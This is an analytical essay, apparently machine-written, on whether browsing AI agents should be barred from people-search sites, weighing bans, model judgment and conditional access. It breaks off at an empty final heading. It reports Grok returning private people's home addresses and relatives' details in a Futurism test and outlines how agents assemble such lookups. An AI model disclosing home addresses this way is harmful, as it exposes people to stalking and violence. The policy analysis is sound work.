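# Should browsing agents be barred from people-search and data broker sites?

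## What people-search sites hold and how browsing agents reach it

People-search sites let anyone type in a name and get that person's age, home address, phone numbers and relatives. Together they cover most adults in the United States. A browsing agent is an AI system that searches the web, opens pages, clicks and fills in forms to finish a task for a user. Unless something stops it, an agent can read a people-search listing as easily as any other web page. People disagree about what, if anything, should stop it. Some want the companies that make agents to block these sites entirely. Others would trust the AI model to judge each request, allow access only under certain conditions, or leave agents alone and use the law to remove the data.

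### Where the data comes from

People-search sites are data brokers that cater to individuals. California's Civil Code, as cited in *Privacy Without Remedy* (2026), defines a data broker as a business that knowingly collects consumers' personal information and sells it to third parties while having no direct relationship with those consumers. Unlike a social network, which mostly holds what its members chose to type in, a broker holds files on people who never opened an account with it, and many of them don't know the file exists. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Tutorial* (2017) lists businesses, government agencies and other individuals as the recipients of this information.

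Much of the data that people-search sites use is public by law. Counties keep property records, courts keep case files, and election offices keep voter rolls, though some states let certain people keep their voter registration private. Brokers add marketing data, such as the details shoppers give when they sign up for a supermarket loyalty card. *Measuring the Accuracy and Effectiveness of PII Removal Services* (He, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) also lists web crawls and other data brokers among the sources. Because brokers buy from each other, one address can end up on many sites whose operators never collected it from public records themselves.

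Besides an address, a full profile may include email addresses, schools and employers, properties the person has owned, marriages and divorces, lawsuits, bankruptcies and arrests, according to Consumer Reports' *Data Defense*. Krebs on Security's *A Close Up Look at the Consumer Data Broker Radaris* (2024) describes reports that also give address and phone records for the person's relatives and associates, so a single report can expose several households. Users can also find someone without knowing their name, through a reverse search that starts from a phone number or an address. The FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, sued one site that charged $10 to "lock" a person's records, alleging among other things that the lock did not block reverse searches.

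Much of this information is wrong. Consumer Reports found stale and incorrect entries mixed in with current ones, and sites sometimes combine the records of people who once lived together. In a study by He and colleagues, 71 people signed up for services that find and remove these records, and they recognised only 41.1% of the records the services found as their own. Those services had each customer's details to search with. Someone who starts with only a name can easily find a real address that belongs to somebody else.

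Most sites show part of a profile for free and charge for the rest. The free part may stop at an age and a town, or it may include a phone number, close relatives and even the street address. Ordinary search results on one well-known site can show age, phone number, address and email, according to He and colleagues, who note that most brokers require a subscription before they show details. Krebs on Security reports a price of $34.99 a month at one group of sites. A paywall therefore protects only some addresses, and it does little to check who is asking. Justin Sherman of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US advocacy group, writes in *Dear Chatbots* (2026) that these brokers often charge a few dollars or even cents and rarely vet buyers seriously.

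Other data brokers sell files or scores to businesses for marketing, fraud checks and insurance pricing. Onerep's *Public vs. non-public data brokers* explains that these companies offer individuals no open directory, so a browsing agent cannot search them for a person by name. *Privacy Without Remedy* gives the example of General Motors, which sold its customers' driving data to two brokers without their consent. The brokers turned the data into risk scores for car insurers, and many drivers then faced higher premiums or were refused cover. That is a serious privacy harm, but browsing agents play no part in it.

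Separating people-search sites from bulk sellers leaves far fewer sites to consider. He and colleagues counted 2,024 brokers of both kinds by merging the lists of ten removal services with the registers of four US states. Consumer Reports selected 13 when it looked for the people-search sites that most people use and that are most likely to appear on the first page of a Google search. Smaller sites still matter, and so do bulk sellers, since their data can flow into public listings. But the question of what agents should be able to open is mostly about people-search sites.

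### Public, but hard to collect

Sherman compares two ways of getting the same address to answer the usual defence of these sites, that they only repeat what is already public. To find it in a paper record, a searcher has to know roughly where the person lives, visit a government building, complete the paperwork and perhaps wait. A searcher anywhere in the country can get it from a broker with only a name and maybe an approximate age.

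Lawyers use the term "practical obscurity" for the privacy people have because scattered public facts are hard to collect. Courts have given the idea some weight. *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2014 case in which the EU's Court of Justice told Google to drop a notice of a man's debt, printed in a newspaper in 1998, from its search results. The notice itself stayed public, but the court was concerned that a search engine can interfere with privacy by pulling such items together, even when every source is open.

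People-search sites had already removed much of this protection before browsing agents arrived, at least for addresses and phone numbers. An agent is therefore usually most fairly compared with a person who spends a few minutes on a search engine, and only rarely with a person at a records counter.

Open-source intelligence, or OSINT, means finding things out from sources that anyone may consult. Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations*, include commercially available information as well as public information, so their definition covers paid people-search reports. Doxxing means finding and exposing someone's address or other identifying details against their will. The word used to suggest posting the details publicly, but Sherman applies it to a chatbot that gives an address to a single user. Even one reader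 can endanger someone hiding from a violent ex-partner. A journalist confirming a source's identity and a stalker may run exactly the same searches. They differ in their purpose and in what they do with the answer, which the search itself doesn't reveal.

### How a browsing agent works

*GapLeak* (Cheong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes web agents from chatbots that mainly retrieve and summarise pages. An agent can also press buttons and fill in and submit forms, even on a site it has never encountered before. Software captures the current state of the browser, as page code, a screenshot or both, and passes it to a language model along with the user's task. The model picks the next action, the software carries it out, and the cycle repeats with the new browser state until the task is done. Commercial web agents include Brave AI Browsing, ChatGPT Atlas and Perplexity Comet, the three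 that *SPILLage* (2026) tested on shopping tasks.

In this arrangement, the model reaches the web only through the surrounding software, which performs or blocks each action the model proposes. A company can put rules in that software that the model cannot override.

Some agents run inside the user's own browser session. If the user is logged in to a paid account on a people-search site, the agent can open full reports that anonymous visitors can't see without paying.

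Many lookups never reach a browser, because the model can call a search tool first. OpenAI's developer documentation lists three actions for its tool: run a search, open a page, and find text within a page. A reasoning model can refine its searches as it reads the results. Developers can also turn off live access, so that the tool uses only cached or indexed material and sends no request to the original site.

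Anthropic's *Web search tool*, the equivalent documentation for its Claude models, shows how much a search alone can deliver. In basic search, the software loads every result into the model's context, the text available to it when it writes. (In newer versions, the model can first run code that filters out irrelevant material.) In the documentation's worked example, the question is when the mathematician Claude Shannon was born. The model runs one search, gets an encyclopedia entry among the results, and answers with the date and a citation, without issuing a separate command to open the page.

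### One lookup in outline

Suppose the agent is looking for a private person instead of the mathematician. A user organising a school reunion asks it for the postal address of Marian Tolliver, a fictional classmate who last lived in Ohio. The model searches for the name and the state. The results include a local news item, a professional profile and two people-search listings, which tend to rank high for ordinary names. Each result comes with an excerpt, and one excerpt gives Tolliver's age as 58, along with a street address and the names of two relatives.

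The lookup could end there. The address is in the model's context, and the agent has opened nothing.

If the excerpt gives only a town, the agent may also open the listing and read the free part. If there are two Marian Tollivers of about the right age, it can compare what it has read, and the news item may mention an employer that fits only one of them. Agents differ most from a plain search engine in this last stage, combining sources, because a search engine leaves the comparison to the user. The agent can also match the wrong person at this stage and present the match to the user as a finding.

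Searching costs very little. Anthropic charges $10 per thousand searches and says single-fact questions typically take one to three, so the searches for one question cost one to three cents, plus charges for the text the model reads and writes.

A consumer chatbot has already done something close to this. In December 2025, Futurism gave Grok, xAI's chatbot, the names of 33 people who were not public figures. According to Sherman, Grok returned correct, current home addresses for at least ten of them and current work addresses for four more, and screenshots showed at least some of the home addresses credited to a data broker. Such a credit does not prove that Grok opened the broker's page. In the Shannon example, the model cited the encyclopedia entry even though it had seen only the search result.

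### Four places to stop a lookup

The company that builds the agent can set site rules, a tool-level restriction that the software around the model enforces regardless of the model's output. A blocklist names sites the agent may not open, while an allowlist names the only sites it may open. Both OpenAI and Anthropic give developers fields for the two kinds of list. As the Tolliver lookup shows, a rule has to cover search results as well as the listings themselves, because a search excerpt can reveal the address before the agent opens a listing. Anthropic's blocked-domain setting does this by keeping results from the named domains out of the search. A list may still miss some of the sites its author meant to cover.

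The model can also use its trained judgment to help with a request, limit its help or refuse, either before searching or after finding an address but before the user sees it. This judgment is the only one of the four safeguards that can take the user's stated reason into account. Sherman asked Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI whether they could provide someone's home address, and all four declined, at least at first. But he named nobody and gave no reason, so the replies are better evidence of the models' default response than of their judgment.

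People-search sites also use paywalls, logins, and software that blocks automated visitors. Websites of many kinds already treat agents differently from people. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) reports pages that block a visitor announcing itself as Anthropic's Claude, or that serve it altered content. Most of the pages that blocked this self-declared visitor served Anthropic's genuine fetcher, which sends its requests from a published network address. So a site can tell a verified agent from one that only claims the name, and any scheme that admits agents on conditions would need a similar check. Search results are again the weak point. A people-search site attracts subscribers by appearing when someone searches for a name, so its owner has good reason to let search engines copy the listing. Once a copy is in the index, an agent can read the excerpt without visiting the site.

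The law can act earlier than any of these, on the data itself. No US federal law gives people a right to opt out of people-search sites, as Consumer Reports notes, but several states have passed their own laws, including some that require data brokers to delete a person's data on request. If a listing and the search engine's copy of it are gone, neither an agent nor a person can find it there, though the deed remains in the county office.

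## The case for barring agents from these sites

The bluntest of these safeguards is a site rule that blocks people-search sites from both the agent's browser and its search results, regardless of the user's reason or the model's assessment of it.

The argument for a ban is that people-search sites sell home addresses, and someone who learns where a person lives can do irreversible harm. The sites have already removed most of the difficulty of finding an address, and agents remove much of what remains. Because a search doesn't reveal its purpose, a big advantage of a rule that applies regardless of purpose is that nobody can get around it by lying. Agent makers already block their products from some other categories of site, so this ban would extend an existing practice.

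Few people dispute that the harm can be severe, but the argument needs evidence of what role the sites play in that harm and what difference an agent makes.

### The record of harm

Of the harms linked to these sites, stalking and domestic abuse have the longest record. Sherman describes a decades-old problem whose victims are mainly women, and he was already urging policymakers to step in when he wrote *People Search Data Brokers, Stalking, and 'Publicly Available Information' Carve-Outs* (2023). *Brokering Safety*, an article in the *California Law Review*, calls the pattern "brokered abuse" and tells the story of Ella, who left an abusive partner and fought for a restraining order. He could still track her, and he also found her parents and made threatening calls to them. Ella says she isn't sure how he got their details.

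Uncertainty like hers makes this hard to measure, because victims don't see the search that led someone to their door. In *Minnesota lawmaker's alleged killer had list of data broker websites in car* (2025), Jeff Jockisch, whose firm protects executives, told The Record that data brokers "get people killed every day" and that the police don't look for the connection. If he is right about the police, that would explain why the evidence is mostly testimony, but it also means that "every day" is an impression rather than a measured rate. An expert who spoke to The Independent had a similar impression, that broker data turns up in stalking and coercive control cases "with alarming frequency".

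Data brokers cause some harm even when no one looks a person up, and blocking agents would not prevent it. For example, EPIC (2024) points out that survivors may avoid legal help that requires personal information, because brokers trade in public court records.

Attacks on public officials are better documented. In July 2020 a lawyer with a grudge went to the New Jersey home of Esther Salas, a federal judge, intending to kill her. He shot dead her 20-year-old son, Daniel Anderl, and critically wounded her husband. Salas said in a video statement that the man knew where she lived and which church her family attended, and had "a complete dossier on me and my family" (*Judge targeted in shooting by misogynistic lawyer calls for more protection*, Los Angeles Times, 2020). She also condemned the companies that sell such details.

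It is less clear whether he got the address from one of those companies. Atlas Data Privacy Corp.'s *Appellees' Joint Response Brief* (2025) states flatly that he got it from data brokers. Atlas sends removal notices on behalf of judges, police officers and others, and it filed the brief in a lawsuit against brokers, so this is one side's account. In *Atlas Data Privacy Corp. v. We Inform, LLC* (2025), the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court hearing the case, wrote only that he researched the address "on the internet". Both sides seem to agree that officials' addresses deserve protection. According to the court, even the companies that Atlas sued concede that New Jersey's law on the subject serves compelling government interests, though they object to how it affects their speech.

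The Minnesota shootings have a more direct link to these sites. On 14 June 2025 Vance Boelter killed Melissa Hortman, a state representative, and her husband Mark at their home. He also shot and badly wounded John Hoffman, a state senator, and his wife Yvette. The Record reported that police found notebooks in his car with the names of more than 45 officials, Hortman's address next to her name, and a list of 11 data brokers. Boelter had noted which were free and how much information each needed. According to an FBI affidavit, his preparations "included identifying several websites" where users can look up addresses and relatives.

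The suspected Minnesota killer's notebook listed people-search sites, which doesn't prove that he used them, though some accounts have treated it as if it did. EPIC's *Data Broker Harms to Public Officials* (2025) cites court documents as showing that he used such sites. It also lists attacks on a New Jersey councilwoman, a Maryland judge and Nancy Pelosi's husband, but the fact that people were attacked at home doesn't show how the attackers found them. 404 Media's *The People Search Sites in the Suspected Minnesota Killer's Notebook* was more careful, noting that the list doesn't prove he found anyone's address this way and that Hortman's address was on her own campaign website. The Minnesota Star Tribune also considered it unclear whether he had used these sites or other public sources.

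No trial settled the point, because Boelter pleaded guilty to every count in June 2026. The Justice Department's announcement, *Boelter Pleaded Guilty for His Role in the Stalking and Murder*, mentions GPS and the internet but not people-search sites. A month later he received two life terms plus 40 years, according to WTOP News' *Man who killed Minnesota lawmaker Melissa Hortman sentenced to life* (2026).

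The court papers show that a man planning murder listed people-search sites and took notes on how they work, but not that any of the sites gave him an address. His notes may be enough for someone who wants to block agents, since they show that people who intend violence consider these sites useful. But blocking agents from the sites would not have hidden an address on a campaign website.

### What an AI system adds

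As far as the public record shows, both attackers did their own research, so supporters of a rule aimed specifically at agents need evidence that AI makes the lookup easier. The most direct evidence is Futurism's December 2025 test of Grok, which Maggie Harrison Dupré reported in *Elon Musk's Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People*.

Futurism tested the free web version of Grok with very short requests. For the 33 private people in the test, Grok gave ten current home addresses, seven outdated ones and four work addresses. In about a dozen cases it returned details of other people, often a list of those with similar names, and sometimes asked for more information to narrow the search. It refused outright only once.

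Grok's answers also included much that nobody had asked for, such as current phone numbers, email addresses, and relatives and their addresses. One answer named several of a person's children. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents, in *Grok AI Chatbot Exposes Sensitive Personal Data of Individuals* (2025), classed the disclosures as harm that had already happened, on the view that exposing the data is itself a violation of privacy. Futurism did not report any physical harm.

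The success rate was ten in 33, but some of the failures could also cause harm. A former address can lead an angry person to whoever lives there now, and a list of people with the same name can lead them to several households.

Dupré thinks Grok's main contribution is sorting. People-search databases are crowded and hard to read, and Grok seemed good at searching them and checking what it found against social media profiles, workplace websites and school records. That fits the last stage of the Tolliver lookup.

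However, nobody gave the same 33 names to a person with a search engine for comparison, so the test shows that a widely available AI product would do the work, but not how much work it saved. It is also unknown how many of the ten addresses came from people-search sites, so we can't tell how many a rule barring agents from those sites would have kept the product from finding.

ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all declined comparable requests from Futurism. This complicates the case for a block, because it suggests that a company can prevent the simplest version of the problem by other means. Supporters can reply that Grok shows what happens when a company doesn't train its model to refuse. But such a company is unlikely to install a blocklist voluntarily, so the example of Grok supports a legal requirement or an industry standard more than it supports advising each company to adopt a block.

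### What Sherman asks for

Sherman wrote *Dear Chatbots* the following month, in response to the Grok test. He argues that AI companies can contribute to doxxing when their chatbots give out an address or explain how to find one elsewhere, and when they lobby to keep it legal to scrape and digitise public records.

He asks the companies to work harder to prevent the first two. He would like regulators to issue guidelines, with industry best practice as a second choice. He also wants researchers to test more models, including some from outside the United States. He expects almost no movement on lobbying, because AI companies depend on scraping for their own training data.

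Sherman asks for less than a site block. A company could comply and still let its agent open people-search sites, for instance to check whether a user's own details are listed there, as long as the agent didn't help anyone find somebody else's home.

In some respects his request also covers more than a block would. It applies to an address from a campaign website as much as to one from a broker. It covers instructions for finding an address too, whereas an agent that can't open a people-search site can still recommend one, as Gemini did when Sherman asked it a follow-up question. But a refusal depends on the model recognising the request for what it is every time, and a block doesn't. The two measures would work together reasonably well.

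Supporters of a block can borrow Sherman's reasoning about effort. He grants that a violent person could learn about these sites from a search engine or a social media post, and he blames the brokers for selling addresses. He still objects when a chatbot saves that person a step, because each step saved makes it easier to find someone.

### Anyone can still look by hand

Sherman's comparison with paper records shows that making information easier to get changes who gets it. This answers the objection that a block leaves the sites online, so a user whose agent refuses can still search for the name themselves. It also answers the brokers' similar defence that the data is already public, which Caroline Kraczon, a lawyer at EPIC, calls an excuse in *How Data Brokers Are Putting Stalking Victims in Danger*.

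Lawmakers have accepted this reasoning before. In 1989 a stalker murdered the actress Rebecca Schaeffer after a private investigator got her address from California's motor-vehicle records. Congress later restricted access to such records nationwide, even though investigators could still find addresses in other ways. 404 Media contrasts that response with how little lawmakers have done about people-search sites.

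Boelter's notebook shows the work that finding someone still takes. He had to find the sites, work out which were free, and learn what information each one needed. An agent would do this work without the user noticing, while someone acting on a sudden impulse might never finish it alone. But Boelter did finish it, and a determined attacker with one target will probably not give up over a few extra minutes. The worst cases on record involve determined attackers, so the argument from effort is weakest in the cases that make people want a block.

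The case for barring agents is much stronger for long lists of names. If a single lookup takes a person five minutes, a thousand would take more than 80 hours, which is enough to deter most people. At Anthropic's prices and three searches per name, an agent's search fees for the same list come to $30, and nobody has to supervise it. That could help someone who wants to intimidate every juror in a district or every officer in a police department. So far this is a reason for caution, as there is no pattern of known cases. The closest known example is Boelter's list of officials, which he compiled himself.

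The objection that people can easily search by hand also partly supports a block. If they can, an honest user loses very little when the agent refuses, while a wrong decision to help could get someone killed. This is probably the best argument for a rule that ignores the user's purpose, but it depends on numbers that nobody has. For example, if one lookup in 10,000 came from someone who meant harm, and the extra effort deterred one in a hundred of those people, a block would stop one dangerous person per million lookups. If searching by hand took everyone else five extra minutes, they would together lose about nine and a half years for each dangerous person stopped. If the effort deterred one in ten, they would lose less than a year.

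Whether either burden is justified depends on how many of those people would have gone on to attack someone. The guesses are also linked, because the easier it is to look someone up by hand, the less a block inconveniences honest users and the fewer dangerous ones it stops. A supporter of a block therefore can't claim that it would barely affect honest users but seriously hinder stalkers, unless most of the benefit comes from stopping bulk lookups.

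### A fixed ban or a default

People who say that agents should stay off these sites may mean either of two rules. The first is a fixed ban, which no user, setting or explanation can lift. The second is a default block, which stays in place until someone with the authority lifts it. That person could be the user, an employer's administrator or someone at the company that makes the agent.

One argument for a block is that it works without anyone having to judge users' intentions. That argument fully supports only a ban that users can't lift. If users can lift the block with one click, a stalker can too, and the block adds only a brief pause, a little effort and perhaps a warning. If users must give a good reason, a person or a model has to judge it, which the block was supposed to avoid. If they must prove something, such as that they are the person listed, the policy amounts to conditional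 access.

A company could also bar agents from these sites outright in its consumer app and block them by default for business customers, who could lift the block under contract. The strict rule would then apply where the company knows least about its users. But any customer able to sign a contract could still run bulk lookups, where a block does the most good.

A fixed ban would hurt people it aims to protect. A woman who has moved away from a violent partner and wants her new address off these sites has to search for her own name, find each listing, send each site a removal request, and check again every few months because entries come back. She may have to do the same for relatives who have lived with her. An agent could do much of this slow, repetitive and often frightening work, but a fixed ban would prevent it. An exception for the sites' removal forms would help, but many requests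 start with finding the listing, which requires the same search her former partner would run to find her.

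## The case for open access under the model's judgment

The former partner's search is dangerous because of what he means to do with the address. A blocklist can't take that into account because it contains only the names of websites. People who favour open access would leave the sites available and train the model to consider who seems to be asking, why, and how much of the answer that person needs. They expect it to refuse sometimes.

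Among the big developers, Anthropic has written rules that come closest to this view. Its *Usage Policy* "focuses on how our products and services are used" and doesn't rule out any industry or line of business as such. The policy's long list of forbidden uses doesn't include opening a people-search site. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*.

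### What people use these sites for

Nobody seems to have published figures on why people look each other up, so any claim about the share of honest lookups is a guess. Asking what each kind of user needs from a listing is more useful, since many don't need an address from the agent.

Someone checking their own listing already knows the address and wants to find out which sites show it. If a violent ex-partner appears at an abuse survivor's new home, she may suspect spyware on her phone when he may simply have looked her up. An agent could check the listings in minutes and give her a better idea of what to fix. Advocates and friends sometimes do this work for survivors because it is so stressful, so a rule that let people search only for themselves would turn away some of those helpers.

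An executor looking for an heir needs an address, and so does someone serving court papers. In both cases, being found can be good for the person sought. The heir gets an inheritance, while a defendant who never receives the papers can lose a case without having heard of it. US law favours reaching people directly. In *Mullane v. Central Hanover Bank* (1950), the Supreme Court held that a newspaper notice was not enough for trust beneficiaries whose addresses the trustee knew. Lost relatives are a harder case, because some people lose touch with their families on purpose. An agent could help pass on a message without revealing where the person lives, and let them decide whether to reply.

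Reporters use the sites to check that a name in a court file belongs to the person they are writing about, which only requires matching records. They also use the sites to contact people for comment, which may require a phone number or home address.

Checking a landlord or a date often takes less personal information. A prospective tenant can use the county's property records, rather than a people-search site, to check whether the person advertising a flat owns it. Someone meeting a stranger from a dating app wants to know whether the name, age and town are real. An agent can confirm those without giving a street address, which matters because someone who has become fixated on a date might word the request in the same way. Anthropic treats a landlord's check on an applicant as high-risk. It requires a qualified person to review any AI recommendation about a rental application, and the landlord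 to tell the applicant that AI played a part.

Many of the people involved in these uses have other options, which weakens the argument against a ban. Professional process servers and large newsrooms can pay for commercial databases. A ban would mostly inconvenience people without subscriptions, such as a litigant with no lawyer or a family settling an estate, and they could still search by hand. Removing personal data from the sites is a stronger argument against a ban, because that work has to be done on the sites.

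### Agents that file removal requests

Anyone can ask people-search sites to take down their details for free, but the process is tedious. They have to find each listing, check that it is theirs, fill in a form, usually give an email address or phone number, and often confirm the request by email. Because entries come back, it makes sense to repeat this every three to six months. If each of the 13 sites that Consumer Reports selected took ten minutes, one person would spend four to nine hours a year. Someone who also did it for two relatives would spend 13 to 26 hours.

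A ban would keep an agent from doing nearly all of this work, because the listings and usually the removal forms are on the banned sites. The agent could still explain the steps or draft a letter, but the reading and clicking take most of the time.

Supporters of a ban can reply that removal doesn't require a general-purpose agent. Several companies sell it as a subscription and use human staff or their own software, so a block on ChatGPT or Claude wouldn't affect them. Californians can also make a single removal request through the state. But the subscriptions cost money, and in a study by He and colleagues, customers recognised as their own fewer than half of the records those services found. An agent already talking to the user can ask about a doubtful match before it sends anything.

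A more serious problem is that people can easily disguise a search for someone as a removal request. Most brokers require the person filing to state that they are acting for themselves or with permission. A stalker could tell an agent that he is the woman he is looking for, ask it to remove her listings, and read her new address in its report. A ban would stop him, but it would also stop everyone who makes the request honestly.

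A model using judgment can read a page without repeating its contents to the user. To get her listings removed, for example, a user gives the agent her current address. The agent looks for matching listings, files the requests, and reports that it found eleven and removed nine, without repeating any detail she didn't supply. An honest user loses little, while a stalker who knows only an old address doesn't learn the new one. But the stalker could still use the agent to confirm a guess, and a survivor may want to know exactly which of her details have leaked. If the agent works in the user's own browser window, the user can also see the pages. Still, a ban rules out this compromise because it stops the agent from reading the pages.

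### One address, three people asking

In a 2004 article and her book *Privacy in Context* (2010), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argues that protecting privacy means making sure that information flows appropriately, which is different from keeping it secret. Under her theory, which she calls contextual integrity, whether a flow is appropriate depends on the norms of the setting, so the same fact can be fine for one person to have and wrong for another. A patient who tells a doctor about an illness expects the doctor to tell a specialist, but not the patient's employer.

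Nissenbaum describes a flow of information by five features: who the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it passes, such as confidentiality, consent or a legal requirement. If any of these departs from the norms of the setting, there is a presumption against the flow. Someone can still defend the flow by showing that it serves the purposes of the setting better than the old norm did.

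Suppose three people ask an agent for the address of Marian Tolliver, the fictional classmate from the school reunion. The address, its subject and its source are the same each time, so only the recipient and the terms differ.

- A former neighbour has a parcel that arrived after Tolliver moved. Neighbours do forward things, and she would probably be glad to have it. But normally she would have chosen whom to give her new address to, and the agent doesn't know whether she left this neighbour out on purpose. It could suggest returning the parcel to the sender.
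- A process server has papers for her in a lawsuit. Her consent doesn't matter here, because courts need a way to reach people who would rather not be reached.
- Her ex-partner is under a restraining order. He should not learn where she lives, and most US states back this up with programmes that give victims a substitute address to use in public records.

Contextual integrity gives a fairly clear answer about the process server and the ex-partner, and a tentative one about the neighbour, but those answers depend on facts that the example supplies. The theory identifies which facts a model would need, but doesn't provide a way to find them out. A real agent has mainly what the user types, and the ex-partner can type that he is a process server.

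The theory also supports an objection to the sites themselves, which supporters of open access might not like. One of Nissenbaum's examples in 2004 was the move of public records onto the internet, which she thought needed a justification even though the records had always been public. When Tolliver bought her house, the county took her address to record the sale. A broker that lets anyone look it up by name has changed who receives the address and on what terms. So someone could accept the theory and conclude that the listing is already a breach, whoever reads it. That seems to be a better argument for taking the data down than for blocking only browsing agents.

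### What the developers' rules allow

Developers publish policies on what customers may do with a product, and some also publish documents that describe how the model should behave.

Anthropic's usage policy forbids customers from compiling dossiers or aggregating personal information on people "in order to harass, intimidate, surveil, or cause harm to the target". This rule depends on purpose, so it leaves room for the executor and the process server. The policy also explicitly exempts journalism, as long as it doesn't serve a forbidden purpose. Other clauses depend less on purpose. Customers may not access private information "such as non-public contact details" without permission, or track someone's physical location without consent.

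The policy doesn't mention public records, so it doesn't settle the most common case. Tolliver's address is in a county deed, so it is arguably public. A broker may have got her mobile number through a shop's loyalty card, and it is unclear whether the number counts as public once anyone can buy it. The word "surveil" is also vague. It probably doesn't cover one check before a first date, but it might cover looking up an ex-partner's address twice a year.

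Customers are also responsible for what their agents do in a browser. Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* gives examples, and some are stricter than the policy they illustrate. Customers may not use agents to create profiles based on people's "sensitive characteristics, or personal circumstances", whatever the purpose. Read literally, that could rule out a family tree compiled to find an heir. None of the examples covers a single address lookup. The usage policy also forbids customers to circumvent "the guardrails or terms of other platforms or services", so even an agent that opens a people-search site to remove its user's own listing may break Anthropic's rules if the site's terms ban automated visitors.

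Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) emphasises good values and compares Claude to a person who has them and is also very good at their job. In an example from ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude*, Claude should assume good intent and answer, for the sake of safety, when a user asks which household chemicals could combine to make a dangerous gas, but should be more hesitant when the user asks for instructions for making one at home. Applied to people-search sites, this approach would favour someone who asks which sites list her address over someone who asks where a named woman lives now. Its weakness is that a careful stalker can word his request like the first one.

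OpenAI's rules depend mainly on what the information is and much less on why someone wants it. The October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, tells them not to reveal private or sensitive details about anyone, including details already on the web (OpenAI, 2025). Neither users nor developers can switch this rule off. Whether information is private depends partly on context. In OpenAI's examples, a model should provide the phone number of a mayor's office but not the mayor's personal mobile number. If someone wants to propose a partnership to a company and asks for its employees' home addresses and credit card details, the model should decline to share them and suggest another way to make contact.

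Public records come up only indirectly. In one sample of bad conduct in the employee example, the model looks up home addresses on Chicago's property map, which suggests that an address can be private even when it is in a public record. But the model also guesses email addresses and looks for Social Security numbers in that sample, so it doesn't settle whether a single lookup would be acceptable. OpenAI's *Privacy designed with intelligence* similarly says that OpenAI trains its models to decline requests for "certain private or sensitive information", including publicly available data about individuals, but the word "certain" leaves it unclear which information this covers.

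OpenAI's policy stops well short of open access under the model's judgment. Context helps determine whether an address is private, but a good reason for wanting a private address doesn't justify disclosing it, because OpenAI allows no "good cause" exception for restricted and sensitive content. On a strict reading, the model must refuse the process server as well as the ex-partner. OpenAI does make an exception for material users supply themselves. For instance, a model may turn an uploaded alumni directory into a spreadsheet of names and phone numbers, since the user already has them. But it may not use a link from the user to retrieve content it would otherwise have to withhold. So a woman could paste in her own listing and get help with a removal letter, but it is less clear that an agent could fetch the listing for her.

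OpenAI also told its models never to ask users about their intent in order to decide whether to refuse. The rule is in a section on illicit behaviour. In one example there, a user asks for the volume of a spherical bomb, and the model should calculate it without asking whether the user plans to build one. OpenAI may have reasoned that malicious users would lie and everyone else would feel accused. A model can still invite an explanation so that it can help in another way. In the mayor example, it offers to find an official channel if the user explains why they want to make contact. But the rule makes it harder for models to judge lookups by purpose, since many honest users won't think to give a reason unless asked.

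OpenAI has since revised the Spec. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mention no change to the privacy rule in the December 2025 and August 2026 updates. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI published a larger revision, which its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes as a reorganisation around five values. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new edition with the old in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them "philosophically and practically similar". OpenAI's separate usage policies, as of October 2025, barred customers from aggregating or distributing people's private information without their authorisation.

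The rules that Google and xAI set for customers were broader. Google's December 2024 generative AI policy forbade tracking or monitoring people without their consent, and using personal data without legally required consent. US law rarely requires consent to read a property record, so the second clause probably doesn't restrict most address lookups. xAI's January 2025 policy prohibited users from violating anyone's privacy but didn't define what that meant. Grok still gave out home addresses later that year. A rule for customers doesn't change what a model does unless the company also trains the model to behave accordingly.

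A ban would do the most good against requests for long lists of names, but a bad purpose is often easiest to see in those requests. A model should be suspicious of a request for the home address of every officer in a police department. But a user could spread the list over many conversations, and each lookup would seem ordinary when judged separately. Detecting this requires monitoring across conversations and accounts. Anthropic says that it monitors use of its products, and it can suspend customers who break its rules. This makes open access safer, but it also raises a privacy concern, because the same monitoring could cover a survivor's searches for her own name.

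## The case for access on conditions

A middle position lets agents use people-search sites, but only if the user passes a check, or only to retrieve part of a listing. Either the agent's developer or the site could impose the condition. Supporters hope to give access to a process server or a woman looking for her own listings, while keeping out her former partner. How well this works depends heavily on the condition.

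### Checks on the user

The lightest check is for the agent to ask the user for confirmation before it opens a people-search site, much as Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, asks before using financial sites. This prevents lookups that nobody intended, such as when an agent planning a school reunion starts collecting home addresses unprompted. But it would not stop a user like Marian Tolliver's ex-partner, who could continue with one click.

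Requiring proof that the user is the person listed is a much stricter condition. It suits removal requests, because a man can't easily pass as the woman he is looking for if he has to show her driving licence. But a licence mainly proves a name, and two women could both be called Marian Tolliver, so the agent would also have to match a birth date or past address against the listing. The condition excludes everyone searching for somebody else, though friends could be allowed to help a survivor with her written permission.

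A company could instead ask users to state a lawful purpose, and keep a log of who looked up whom and why. This works for many more kinds of user. It would probably deter some people from looking up an ex on impulse, and the log would give the police leads after a crime. But the log raises the same privacy concern as monitoring, since it shows who is looking for whom.

If the company admitted only licensed professionals, such as private investigators, it could check each licence once instead of assessing every request. But this rule would help the people who need agents least and shut out a family settling an estate.

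### Limits on the answer

The agent could also serve everyone but return less information. If it reports that Tolliver lives in Dayton and leaves out the street, the reunion organiser knows she has found the right Marian and can look for another way to reach her. The town is also enough for someone checking a date's story, but the process server and the neighbour with the parcel need the street address. A stalker still learns which town to search, and in a small town that could be enough to find someone. The limit also fails if the user can watch the agent's browser window.

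A cap on how many people each account can look up would limit bulk searches, where the case for a ban is strongest. Suppose the cap were five people a month. Most families and tenants would never notice, but someone with a list of 1,000 names would need more than 16 years, or a lot of accounts. The company would have to count people rather than searches, keep the count across conversations, and make new accounts hard to open. Reporters and genealogists would need a higher limit. The cap would not protect a stalker's single target, so it would need to be combined with another safeguard, but it would provide much of a ban's benefit with little inconvenience to ordinary users.

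### Records that already require a purpose

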